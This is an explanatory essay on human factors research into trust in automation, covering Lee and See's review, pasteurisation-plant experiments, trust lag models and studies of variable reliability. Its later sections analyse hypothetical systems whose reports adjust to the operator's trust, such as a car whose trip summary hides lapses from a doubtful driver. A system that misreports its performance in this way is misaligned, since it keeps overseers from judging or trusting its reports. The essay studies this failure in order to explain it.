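# The assumption of fixed reliability in theories of trust in automation

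## How operators learn how far to trust a machine

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems. People who supervise a machine have to decide, sometimes many times an hour, whether to let it act or to take over, and they seldom understand it well enough to decide by analysis. The engineer Thomas Sheridan argued in the 1970s that people rely on trust to make this choice, much as they do in dealing with each other, and laboratory experiments followed from the late 1980s. Most researchers now start from *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004) that combined those experiments with work on trust in psychology, sociology and management.

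Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. A car's lane-keeping system does all of these. A camera picks out the lane markings, software estimates the car's position between them and chooses a correction, and a motor turns the wheel. The driver is the operator, the person who uses or supervises the system and decides whether to rely on it. The system's reliability is the proportion of tasks of a given kind, in given conditions, that it performs correctly. The definition includes conditions because a system that holds its lane through 98 of 100 bends on a dry motorway may manage only 80 of 100 on a wet road with worn paint.

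Trust, in this literature, is the operator's attitude that the system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the system steer or following its advice. Some researchers combine the two by defining trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish them because other things also affect behaviour. A driver may trust the system but steer by hand because switching it on takes too long, or doubt it but use it anyway at the end of a twelve-hour day. Self-confidence also affects reliance, since people who trust a controller only moderately will still hand over to it if they think they would do worse themselves.

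Operators can rely on automation too much or too little. Misuse is relying on automation when its performance does not justify it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. A driver who reads messages while the car steers through roadworks is also misusing lane-keeping. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with their new automatic controllers. Turning lane-keeping off for good after a single odd tug at the wheel is another example.

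### Matching trust to capability

Lee and See describe appropriate trust using a graph, with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the operator's trust on the vertical axis. Trust matches capability along the diagonal, and calibration is how closely the two match. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which may lead to disuse.

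An operator's trust can also lack resolution or specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or mode instead of to the whole machine, and temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. To put numbers on these, suppose a driver can state their trust as the percentage of manoeuvres they expect the system to get right. This simplifies trust, which is an attitude and more than a forecast, but it puts trust and reliability on the same scale. The figures below are invented.

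| Mismatch | Reliability | Driver's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | 80% on a wet road with worn paint | 95% |
| Distrust | 98% on a dry motorway | 60% |
| Poor resolution | From 50% to 98% across five kinds of road | From 72% to 78% across the same roads |
| Low functional specificity | 98% at lane-keeping, 70% at automatic lane changes | 84% for both |
| Low temporal specificity | Falls from 98% to 70% during twenty minutes of rain | 95% throughout |

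The driver who rates both functions 84% reliable is right on average but trusts the lane-keeping too little and the lane changes too much. Good overall calibration can therefore hide errors that matter on the road, which is why Lee and See want evaluators to measure resolution and specificity too, particularly where performance depends heavily on context.

### What trust rests on

Three kinds of information can support an operator's trust. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, including its reliability and predictability. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it as they intended. For the lane-keeping system, performance is its record over the last few hundred kilometres. Process includes its use of a camera to find the lane from painted lines. Purpose might be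 to support an attentive driver on a motorway.

People infer one basis of trust from another. A driver who knows that the system uses a camera to follow lane markings can predict trouble in snow without having tried it, and one who has seen the system drift where the markings end can guess that it uses a camera. Trust with several bases also tends to be steadier than trust with only one. Between people, purpose matters most because it covers loyalty, goodwill and whether the other person has a motive to lie. On Lee and See's account, a machine's purpose is its designers' purpose, since the machine has no intentions of its own and does not act differently because someone trusts it.

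The psychologist Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to develop as it does in close relationships, beginning with predictability, moving on to dependability (a judgement about the partner's general character) and ending with faith. When she and Neville Moray tested this, they found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start. Lee and See's explanation is that the operators had read a description of what the equipment was for before they had seen how it performed, so their trust was based first on its purpose. On this view, trust does not pass through a fixed series of stages but grows from whatever information is available.

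A repeat of the experiment did not support the reversed order. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) tested twelve students in Japan and found that dependability was the best predictor at every point. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) published the result in *Revisiting human-machine trust*. The sample was small, and predictability and dependability correlated so strongly at some points that the analysis could barely separate their effects. Still, the result fits the looser claim about available information better than it fits either sequence.

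Operators reason deliberately about evidence, but they also judge by category and reputation, and they react emotionally when a machine violates their expectations. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people responded more slowly to an alarm after false alarms, until gossip that understated the false-alarm rate cancelled the effect. Web users judge a site's credibility partly by its photographs and layout. Operators of complex equipment mostly see a display rather than the automation at work, so how well their trust matches the machine's capability depends on what the display shows and how it shows it.

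### The pasteurisation plant

Much of the evidence on how trust changes comes from one family of simulations, in which volunteers ran a small pasteurisation plant. In the version that Jieun Lee rebuilt, raw milk flows from a vat through a heater to a three-way valve. The valve sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, discards hotter milk as burnt, and returns cooler milk to the start. The operator tries to maximise output by adjusting the flow and the heating, and can set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The score gives the operator ground-truth feedback, meaning information from outside the system about whether the system was right.

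John Lee and Neville Moray published the first of their experiments with such a plant in 1992. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run automatically or manually. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust had risen slowly while the pump worked, and it dropped sharply after each fault.

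John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation he wrote under Moray, reported that both transient and continuous faults affected trust gradually, over several trials. After a transient fault, trust fell and then recovered. Under a continuous fault, it fell until operators understood the problem and found a way to work around it. Trust could then rise again even though the pump was still faulty. A faulty pump did not lower trust in other controllers that worked independently of it.

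In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) varied the kind of fault in a pump. The pump's response and its display could each be accurate, off by a constant amount or off at random, which made nine combinations. They found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one with no effect on the plant's output. A small unpredictable error reduced trust more than a large constant one, presumably because an operator can correct for a pump that always runs 10% fast. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and otherwise did the job by hand.

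Operators also monitored trusted automation less, which makes it harder for experience alone to calibrate trust. An operator who watches less misses more faults, and unnoticed faults cannot lower trust. Distrust can also prevent operators from learning how reliable a machine is. A driver can look at a rain sensor's reading without acting on it, but an operator who has taken over a pump by hand no longer sees how the automatic controller would have performed. Lee and See suggest that this is one reason trust in the pump did not recover fully when its reliability improved.

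The details are less certain to hold for other people. In Jieun Lee's replication, random errors in the display lowered trust from about 83 to 75 on a hundred-point scale, but errors in the pump had no clear overall effect. Her participants also left the pump on automatic for about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original. Students who grew up with automatic devices may have different initial attitudes to automation, but she also notes that some of them never identified the errors and that her plant's settings may have differed from the original's.

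### How fast trust catches up

The pasteurisation data suggested that trust follows a simple mathematical form, a first-order lag, in which a change in the machine moves trust most at first and the remaining effect dies away exponentially. Lee and See report that a time-series model of this sort accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. According to John Lee's dissertation, the model included self-confidence and each person's standing bias for or against automatic control as well as trust. Together these accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers, so the figures don't measure the effect of trust alone.

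Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, wrote the lag as an equation. Leaving out a term for random variation, it is

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n)

where T(n) is trust on trial n, B(n) is what the operator currently believes about the automation's capability, and s, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight new information gets. At s = 0 trust never moves, and at s = 1 it jumps straight to the current belief. They took s = 0.5 from the 1992 experiment.

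Suppose a controller's reliability falls from 90% to 60% and stays there, and that the operator's trust starts at 90. If the operator sees the new reliability at once, B is 60 from the first trial. With s = 0.5, trust falls to 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 after one trial, 67.5 after two and 63.75 after three, so the operator still overtrusts the controller by nearly four points. An operator whose trust adjusts more slowly, with s = 0.1, would need twenty trials to get that close.

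Real operators do not see a change in reliability at once, and Gao and Lee added a second lag for this. Belief closes only a fraction 1/b of its distance from the true capability on each trial, where b = 1 stands for a perfectly transparent interface and larger values for more opaque ones. They fitted the model to an experiment with 24 people, some of whom heard a continuous sound that tracked the state of the plant while others heard unrelated noise. Values of b = 2 for the sound and b = 10 for the noise gave a good fit. Putting those values into the example makes a large difference:

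| Trials after the drop | Perfect interface (b = 1) | Informative sound (b = 2) | Unrelated noise (b = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 75 | 82.5 | 88.5 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 75 | 86.4 |
| 3 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| 5 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 79.8 |

The columns differ only in the interface, with the same machine and the same operator inertia in each. After five trials, an operator using one interface is nearly calibrated, while an operator using another still overtrusts the controller by about twenty points.

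Reliance changes less smoothly than trust. In the model, an operator switches between manual and automatic control only when the difference between trust and self-confidence passes a threshold. This reproduces the experimenters' repeated observation that people used a controller for a whole trial or not at all. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance across four conditions. Gao and Lee chose several of its parameters by searching for a good fit, so the result is better evidence that the model can describe reliance than that it would predict the behavior of a new group of operators.

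The equation does not account for failures and successes affecting trust by different amounts. Yang and colleagues gave 75 people a picture-recognition task with an automated adviser that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In each of 40 trials, participants made their own choice, saw the advice, chose again, learned whether their final answer was correct and then rated their trust. A failure by the adviser lowered trust more than a success raised it. Trust fell further when the participant's final answer was wrong, and a success raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong. So two operators can see the same adviser make the same errors and end up trusting it to different degrees, depending on how the errors affected their own results.

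### What designers should do about it

Lee and See's design advice, which they call tentative, starts with aiming for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. A friendlier voice or a more realistic picture may well make people rely on a system more, but that helps only those who trusted it too little. They ask designers to evaluate any human-like features with this in mind.

Most of the remaining recommendations are ways to give operators one of the three kinds of information. For performance, designers should show the automation's past record and how it varies with the situation. A lane-keeping display that reports 96% over the last month is less useful to a driver than one that gives separate figures for dry motorways and wet country roads. For process, they should simplify the algorithm or show its intermediate results in a form the operator can follow, such as the lane edges the camera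 has currently found. For purpose, they should state what the system is for and which conditions it suits, in terms of the operator's own goals. Training should also cover all three, including how reliable the automation is likely to be and which situations change that, and it should correct mistaken ideas that operators have picked up from colleagues. Emergencies are an exception, because some decisions leave no time for a person to deliberate, and Lee and See would give the automation final authority over some of these.

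Making a system easier to understand can make it less capable. Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs efficiently and reliably, from trustable automation, whose workings let an operator form appropriate trust, and they think the simpler machine may sometimes be the better choice. A driver might be safer with a lane-keeping system that handles 90% of bends and fails only where the lane markings are missing than with one that handles 95% but fails in places nobody can predict.

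## What "fixed reliability" means and what Lee and See assumed

Lee and See advise showing operators a machine's past performance, which helps only if that performance is some guide to what the machine will do next. One could therefore complain that trust research treats reliability as fixed, when real machines wear out, receive new software and perform badly in snow. Whether the complaint is fair depends on what "fixed" means, and the word can stand for at least four claims.

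### Four claims about reliability

| Claim | A lane-keeping system of which it is true |
|---|---|
| Reliability is constant | It handles 95% of bends, on every road and in every year |
| Reliability changes for reasons unrelated to the operator | It drops from 95% to 88% as grit scratches the camera |
| Reliability changes with context | It handles 98% of bends on dry motorways and 80% on wet country roads |
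| Reliability does not depend on the operator's trust | It steers the same way through the same bend for a confident driver and a doubtful one |

Rain is also unrelated to the operator, so a system that fails in rain fits two of these descriptions. The two are still worth distinguishing because a driver can see rain but not a scratched lens.

Let R be reliability, t time, c the context (road, weather, traffic) and T the operator's trust. In the most general case, R = f(t, c, T). If reliability is constant, f has the same value for all t, c and T. If reliability changes on its own over time, f depends on t, and if it changes with context, f depends on c. If reliability is independent of trust, f does not depend on T, so we can write R = f(t, c).

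Reliability that is constant therefore can't depend on trust, but reliability that varies may not depend on it either. A lane-keeping system can get worse every winter and fail in every storm, regardless of how much its driver trusts it. Pointing out that machines change shows that their reliability isn't constant, but not that it depends on trust.

Driving records can make a system's reliability seem to depend on the driver's trust when it doesn't. For example, a system might handle 98% of bends on dry motorways and 80% on wet country roads. A doubtful driver who uses it only on dry motorways sees it succeed 98% of the time, while a confident driver who uses it equally on both kinds of road sees it succeed 89% of the time. The confident driver's figure is lower only because it includes harder roads. On the same kind of road, the system is equally reliable for both drivers. Testing whether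 reliability depends on trust therefore requires comparing the same tasks in the same conditions.

The assumption that matters for calibration is that the system does not detect signs of how much its operator trusts it and adjust its behaviour in response. The broader claim that reliability is independent of trust is false even for some simple machines. A driver who trusts the camera may stop cleaning it, which makes the system less reliable. Software that learns from examples may improve faster when people use it more. In both cases, trust affects the system through what people do, and the system needs no information about their attitudes.

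If a system did adjust in this way, there might be no correct level of trust to learn. Suppose a system takes bends cautiously for drivers whose trust is 80 or below, and gets 90% of the bends right, but takes them faster for everyone else, and gets only 70% right. A driver whose trust is 90 trusts it too much. If that driver's trust falls to 70, the system's reliability rises to 90%, and the driver now trusts it too little. No level of trust matches the system's reliability, because the reliability changes whenever trust crosses 80.

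### What a machine does and what it shows

The claims so far are about a system's performance. Its presentation is everything it shows or says about that performance, including confidence, explanations, warnings and reports of success. A reporting rule links what the system registers about its performance to what it presents. For example, a car might light an amber lamp whenever its camera loses both lane edges for half a second.

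A system's performance can respond to the operator without its presentation doing so, and vice versa. For example, a car might slow down before bends when the driver's hands leave the wheel, but show every driver the same green lane symbol. Another car might steer identically for everybody but stop reporting its near misses to drivers who have switched it off twice that week. The second car has responsive presentation, meaning that its rule for what to report depends on the operator's trust, reliance or reactions. Measuring how well it steers would not reveal this.

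Experimenters have long separated a machine's performance from how it is presented, though for other purposes. In Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant, the display could be wrong while the pump was right, but neither kind of error depended on the operator's trust. Lee and See describe a signal-detection task by Montgomery and Sorkin (1996) in which brightness showed how reliable each source of information was, and people gave more weight to the reliable sources. The brightness depended only on the source's reliability. Similarly, Gao and Lee's lag equations predict trust from inputs that include the machine's capability and the opacity of its interface, and trust affects neither.

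### What Lee and See allow to change

Lee and See allow reliability to vary. Their concept of temporal specificity would have no use if the automation's capability never changed. They apply it both to faults and to changes of situation that alter what the automation can do. They write that bad weather and a history of poor maintenance can degrade the automation's performance and make reliance inappropriate.

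They also sort faults by how long they last. An acute failure is temporary, such as a breakdown that a technician repairs, restoring the machine's old capability. A chronic failure is a lasting decline or deficiency; their example is a software bug. Since trust responds differently to the two, an operator who sees a machine fail has to judge whether its reliability has changed permanently.

Context matters just as much in their account. The same automation may do well in some circumstances and badly in others, so appropriate trust requires an operator to know when it does well and when it does badly. Lee and See cite work by Masalonis (2000) in which training helped air traffic controllers match their trust to a decision aid whose reliability depended on the situation. They also cite Bisantz and Seong's (2001) finding that sabotage affects trust differently from hardware or software failure,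 and they suggest that operators of some systems may need to tell enemy action from undirected variation. So Lee and See do consider reliability that changes because somebody wants to deceive or harm the operator, but in their account that person is an outsider who attacks the automation.

Lee and See describe trust as part of a closed loop. Trust influences whether the operator relies on the automation, reliance influences what the operator sees of it, and what the operator sees influences trust. The loop is strongest for automation such as the pump controller, which operators can observe only while they rely on it.

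Small initial differences in trust can therefore grow. Suppose two operators have identical controllers, but one starts with trust just above the level needed to hand over control and the other starts just below it. The first hands over control, sees the controller succeed and comes to trust it more, while the second works by hand and learns little about it. Lee and See think this may explain some of the large differences between individuals in experiments. They add that trust that lags behind the automation's capability acts as a time delay in the feedback loop and makes reliance unstable, because the operator is responding to the machine's past capability. Some operators avoid this problem by deliberately accepting worse results for a while to learn how the automation behaves.

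None of this makes the controller respond to trust. Trust changes the operator's sample of the controller's behaviour, because the operator decides when to let it act and when to look. Under responsive presentation, the system also influences what goes into that sample, in response to something it has registered about the operator. The closed loop does not include this influence. In the model, capability comes from the surrounding context, and the display conveys information about it.

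### Symmetry and intention

Lee and See explicitly state the assumption that automation does not respond to trust when they explain why findings about trust between people may not carry over to machines. Trust between people often forms part of an exchange. Each person is aware of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust, and how others see us influences what we do. Someone may, for example, act in a trustworthy way to get a favourable response. Lee and See write that there is "no such symmetry" between people and machines, and that people therefore trust and respond to automation differently.

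Their main evidence is an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), again with a pasteurisation plant. Some participants could hand a pump to an automatic controller. Others could hand it to what they believed was another operator, though the same automatic controller ran the pump. Participants were more likely to delegate to the supposed operator if they thought others saw them as untrustworthy. This belief had no such effect on delegation to the machine. Trust also predicted delegation to the machine more strongly than delegation to the supposed operator.

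This is good evidence about what people believe, because participants thought about how they appeared to a partner only when they took the partner to be human. It cannot be evidence about how machines behave, because the same controller played both partners and its behavior never depended on participants' opinions. If people expect the same of a system that does adjust to them, they will be wrong, and the experiment could not have revealed this mistake.

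The other difference that Lee and See stress is that automation lacks intentions, although they expect people to attribute motives to it as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human features such as speech. A machine without intentions can still be responsive. For example, a simple program can make an alert louder when a driver looks away. Lee and See's review includes a clearer example, a brain-imaging study by Rilling and colleagues (2002) of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate and each can gain by exploiting the other. One brain region became active when people played with either humans or a computer that responded cooperatively to their behaviour, while a second became active only with humans. The computer had no intentions, but its moves depended on whether the person had cooperated.

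Early in the review, Lee and See also mention proposals for computers that sense a user's emotional state and respond to it, which they treat as a way to improve interaction. They describe adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine according to the capabilities of the person and the situation, as a way to keep operators alert. But they do not propose a model in which the automation's behaviour, or what it shows about itself, depends on the operator's trust. The lack of symmetry is best read as a generalisation about the automation of 2004, reasonable for pumps and autopilots, rather than as a necessary feature of machines.

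### Experiments that change reliability on a schedule

Several research teams have studied automation whose reliability varies. Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues suspected that people stop checking automation when its reliability stays constant. They drew on Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a fixed view that people form when they first encounter something and that hardens when they keep encountering it in the same form. They reasoned that imperfect automation should encourage such a view if its reliability is constant, but keep people's minds open if its reliability varies.

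*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a test with 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in each ten-minute block. When the program detected a fault, a red light came on and the program corrected it in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

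In the constant condition, the program detected 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every block for some participants and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the others. In the variable condition, it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes. Reliability averaged about 72% in both conditions, so any difference between them had to come from the alternation. The experimenters warned all participants that the program was not completely reliable.

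From the second block onwards, people in the variable condition caught significantly more of the faults that the program missed than people in the constant condition did. After the fourth block they were catching more than 80%, while the constant group stayed at a low level. The constant group's results did not differ significantly between the better and the worse program. When the experimenters switched the program off for the last twenty minutes, the constant group improved but still did not reach the variable group's level.

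Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. The difference between constant and variable reliability appeared after about twenty minutes. It disappeared when monitoring the gauges was the only task, because people caught the program's failures very efficiently in both conditions. Lee and See report that later experiments found similarly poor monitoring among highly experienced pilots and when faults were infrequent.

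These experiments measured how well people detected faults, which is only indirect evidence about trust. "Complacency" may also be too simple a name for the cause. According to Lee and See, a related study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) found that people who scored high on a complacency scale caught more failures under constant reliability than low scorers did (53.4% against 18.7%). Still, the results establish that constant reliability has effects of its own, so an experimenter who holds it constant for simplicity may be making operators less watchful.

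Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), steadily raised or lowered the reliability of an automated aid and measured trust itself. Ninety-eight online participants judged whether a pattern of squares, shown for 1.2 seconds, was more blue or more orange. The ratio was 51 to 49, so the task was hard, and the aid recommended an answer. For 53 participants, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 trials, in steps of ten percentage points. For the other 45, it fell by the same steps. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary between blocks but not how. They rated their trust on a hundred-point scale every ten trials.

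When the aid got worse, trust began high and fell after a delay. When the aid improved, trust also fell, even though the aid made no mistakes in the last block. These participants still gave more correct answers as the aid improved, which suggests that they kept using it. In a second experiment, with 49 new participants, the aid's reliability started at 70% and reached 100% by the fourth block. Trust rose until that point and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover after a very unreliable start, and that people should first use an automated aid when it is already reasonably reliable, at about 70%.

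Some other results fit this explanation less well. During the first block, people with the 70% aid trusted it less than people with the 50% aid trusted theirs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the worse aid made the worse first impression. The two groups were also recruited in separate rounds, so they may have differed from the start.

Participants also had little information about the aid's accuracy, because nobody told them whether it was right. Suppose a person judges 65% of the patterns correctly without help. If the aid improved from guessing to perfect, that person's disagreements with it would fall only from 50% of trials to 35%, and the person might well blame the remaining ones on the aid.

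Lack of feedback cannot explain everything, however. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people a similar task and told them the right answer after every trial. Trust still stayed roughly level whether reliability rose or fell, and it was higher among people whose aid had started out perfect.

People's behaviour tracked changes in the aid's reliability somewhat better than their trust did. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had another 80 people answer before and after seeing the aid's advice, and counted how often they switched answers when the aid disagreed with them. Trust did not change detectably. People switched more often as the aid improved and less often as it deteriorated, but only the difference between the two trends was significant,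 not either trend by itself.

### Estimating reliability and rating trust

People do better when asked about reliability. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with an automated adviser. After each decision, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the probability that the adviser's next classification would be right. In one experiment the adviser's reliability alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions, and in another it dropped from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% before returning to 90%. The experimenters did not announce these changes. Across the 240 students in the analysis, average estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully caught up.

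Strickland and colleagues then compared several accounts of how such estimates change. The simplest learning rule resembles the lag equation for trust:

r(new) = r(old) + α × (outcome − r(old))

Here r is the estimated reliability, the outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets how much each result changes the estimate. The version that fitted best runs this rule twice, with a small α for a slow-changing estimate and a large α for a fast-changing one. In this version, people normally report the slow estimate, but they switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, which would suggest that the adviser has changed.

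The average values for one group of students were about 0.03 for the slow α, 0.35 for the fast α and 0.31 for the threshold. If a person with these values has both estimates at 90% and the adviser makes a mistake, the slow estimate drops to 87% and the fast one to 59%. The gap is still below the threshold, so the person reports the slow estimate, 87%. After a second mistake the estimates are 85% and 38%. The gap now exceeds the threshold, so the person reports the fast estimate, 38%. One correct answer then raises the fast estimate to 60%, which brings the gap back below the threshold, and the person reports 85% again. Such a person notices change quickly but has some false alarms.

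The comparison also included a model in which the adviser's true reliability never changes, so old and recent results count equally. This model described the students much less well than the two-speed rule did, even those whose adviser stayed at 75% throughout. Operators do not seem to assume that reliability is constant. They give extra weight to recent results, as though the machine might have changed, even when it has not.

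Sarter and Lu (2019) ran a smaller experiment, reported in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, in which ten people received feedback on the automation's performance and ten on their own while the system's reliability changed. Feedback on the automation was better at helping people revise their estimates of its reliability in time, especially when the changes were large and long, but it had no effect on their trust ratings or their performance. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on trust. Still, the result agrees with the colour-judging experiments and suggests that knowing a machine has improved may not be enough to make someone trust it more.

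### Theory and laboratory convention

Of the four claims, only constant reliability is purely a laboratory convention. It contradicts what Lee and See wrote, but it is convenient because it gives the experimenter one number to compare with trust. In the doctoral thesis *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez observed that earlier research had concentrated on the automation's error rate and almost completely ignored how errors are distributed in time.

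Lee and See's theory holds that reliability changes for reasons unrelated to the operator and with context. Otherwise, they would have no reason to distinguish acute from chronic failures or to ask whether an operator's trust is specific to the situation.

The theory also assumes that reliability is independent of trust, since its closed loop needs a capability that trust does not alter. The experiments build in the same assumption. In the colour and ship tasks, a schedule fixed how often the automation would be right in each block, and participants could not change the schedule by trusting the aid more or less. The same was true of the gauge-monitoring program. Such experiments can show how trust responds to automation whose reliability does not depend on trust, but they cannot show that automation is like this in general, because the experimenters fixed its reliability in advance.

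Experimenters used fixed schedules even when they were studying automation that adapts to people. Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report opened with adaptive automation in aircraft, where a task could pass to the machine in response to the pilot's workload or performance. But when they tested the idea, they switched tasks from manual to automatic control and back at ten-minute intervals. This schedule made the benefits of switching easy to measure and prevented the pilot from influencing the machine. Even the adaptive designs they had in mind responded to the pilot's workload or performance, not to the pilot's trust in the automation.

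### Four cars

A software update can change how reliably a car keeps its lane. The change doesn't depend on the driver's trust, so the case falls within Lee and See's theory. It is still a difficult case, because six months of good experience with the old version may be a poor guide to the new one, and the dashboard may look the same. Tan and colleagues use the term "silent reliability degradation" for automation that gets worse without any explicit sign, leaving operators to infer the decline from a few scattered errors. Telling the driver which version is running, and since when, would at least show which past experience still applies.

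The update is harder to classify if the manufacturer wrote it because too many drivers were switching the system off. Drivers' trust has then collectively influenced the car's behavior, or the description it gives of itself, although no single driver's trust made a noticeable difference. The car's behavior during one journey still doesn't depend on its driver's trust, but over several years the manufacturer changes the product in response to the trust of many thousands of customers.

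A car that fails in rain is the easiest of the four cases. Its reliability depends on context, so Lee and See's advice to show how past performance varies with the situation applies directly. Separate figures for wet and dry roads would mean the same thing to every driver.

When a car warns an inattentive driver, the effect on calibration depends on what the warning is about. A message telling the driver to watch the road concerns the driver, and can be accurate while the car steers without difficulty, whereas a message that the camera is losing the lane markings concerns the car. If the car shows the camera message earlier to drivers who are looking away, its reporting rule depends on their behaviour, and inattention is often a sign of trust, because people monitor trusted automation less. Suppose the camera struggles on ten bends, and the car warns an attentive driver about two of them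 and an inattentive driver about eight. This difference may be justified, since the inattentive driver needs more time to react. But anyone who judges the camera by counting warnings will think it struggled four times as often in the inattentive driver's car, when it struggled on the same ten bends in both.

A car that words its reports differently for a doubtful driver is a clear example of responsive presentation. Lee and See report a related finding in their review, that users with dominant personalities tend to like software that gives firm directions, while submissive users tend to like more tentative phrasing. A designer who followed that finding would make the same advice sound more certain to some people than to others. Each user could still learn from experience how often a given phrase turns out to be right, because personality changes slowly. But doubt can change within a single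 drive, so if the car chooses firmer words whenever the driver seems hesitant, the same phrase will be right more often on some days than on others.

Suppose two such cars each take 100 bends, 92 of them cleanly and 8 with a wheel on the line. One has a confident driver, and its trip summary lists all eight lapses. The other has a driver who has been switching the system off, and its summary lists three lapses and describes the other five bends as "completed". According to the summaries, the first car took 92% of its bends cleanly and the second 97%. Somebody would have to check the driving itself to discover that the cars steer equally well.

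## Why calibration can fail when reports respond to the operator

Both of those drivers could read every trip summary carefully and still form different estimates of the same steering. Lee and See hold that trust rests largely on observing what the automation does, and both drivers have observed a great deal. For observation to bring trust into line with capability, four things have to be true:

1. The system has some property, such as its reliability on a given kind of task, that stays stable long enough for the operator to estimate it.
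2. A steady reporting rule links that property to what the operator sees.
3. The reporting rule does not depend on the operator's trust, reliance or reactions.
4. The operator sees enough outcomes to check the reports against them.

When all of these hold, judging a machine is an ordinary problem of estimation, and the operator's estimate gets better with experience.

### A system that displays "sure" or "unsure"

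Suppose a system gets 75% of its tasks right. Before each task it displays either "sure" or "unsure", and each label appears half the time. The system is right on 90% of the "sure" tasks and 60% of the "unsure" ones. A success earns 100 points and a failure earns none, while the operator can earn 80 points by doing any task by hand. Relying on the system therefore earns more on average than working by hand only when the system's chance of success is above 80%.

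| What the operator does | Average points per task |
|---|---|
| Relies on the system every time | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 |
| Does everything by hand | 80 |
| Relies on "sure" and does "unsure" tasks by hand | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 80 = 85 |

On average this system is worse than its operator, so its whole benefit comes from the labels. An operator who knew only the overall figure of 75% would be perfectly calibrated and would rightly never use the system. The extra five points come from resolution, the operator's ability to trust the system more on some tasks than on others.

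In a variant of this example, once the operator has declined a task, the system displays "sure" on every later task. Its reliability does not change, since it still gets 90% of the easier half right and 60% of the harder half, but the label no longer distinguishes the two. An operator who keeps relying on every "sure" averages 75 points, while one who realizes this works by hand and gets 80.

An operator who uses the labels sensibly will trigger this almost at once, because using them means declining "unsure" tasks. On average, only one "sure" task comes before the first "unsure" one, so the labels gain the operator about ten points over the system's whole life. An operator who never declines a task keeps the informative labels forever but averages 75, because relying on the system for every task makes no use of them.

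### What fails without each premise

An operator's experience with a system becomes outdated when the system's reliability changes. If a weekly update reset the accuracy of its "sure" reports to an arbitrary value between 50% and 100%, last week's record would not help the operator predict this week's accuracy. Slow drift does less harm because the operator's trust only lags behind the system's reliability.

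A system can also change the standard by which its operator judges it. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) point out that AI may change a user's beliefs, preferences or goals, while calibration assumes a fixed reference point. Suppose that after months of use the operator finds manual work so tedious that a task done by hand is worth only 70 points. Relying on the system for everything, at 75 points, now beats doing everything by hand, though the system has not improved. Benk and Sokol make this case without an experiment, and they apply it to ill-defined decisions in which people are still working out what they want. For a pump or a lane-keeping system, a fixed reference point seems a safe assumption.

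If the reporting rule changes for reasons unrelated to the operator, the operator's past experience is misleading for a while. For example, an update might make the system report "sure" on four tasks in five by adding some of the harder ones. The accuracy of "sure" reports would then fall to about 79%, just under the level that justifies relying on them. Once the new rule has settled, the operator corrects the mistake through new experience.

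When an operator takes over a pump by hand, they don't see how the system would have run it, so errors in their estimate of its reliability go uncorrected. For example, an operator who succeeds 80% of the time by hand might decline to use the system on every task it marks "unsure". If the system's success rate on those tasks then rose from 60% to 88%, the operator's would be eight percentage points lower than the system's, and they would have no sign of it.

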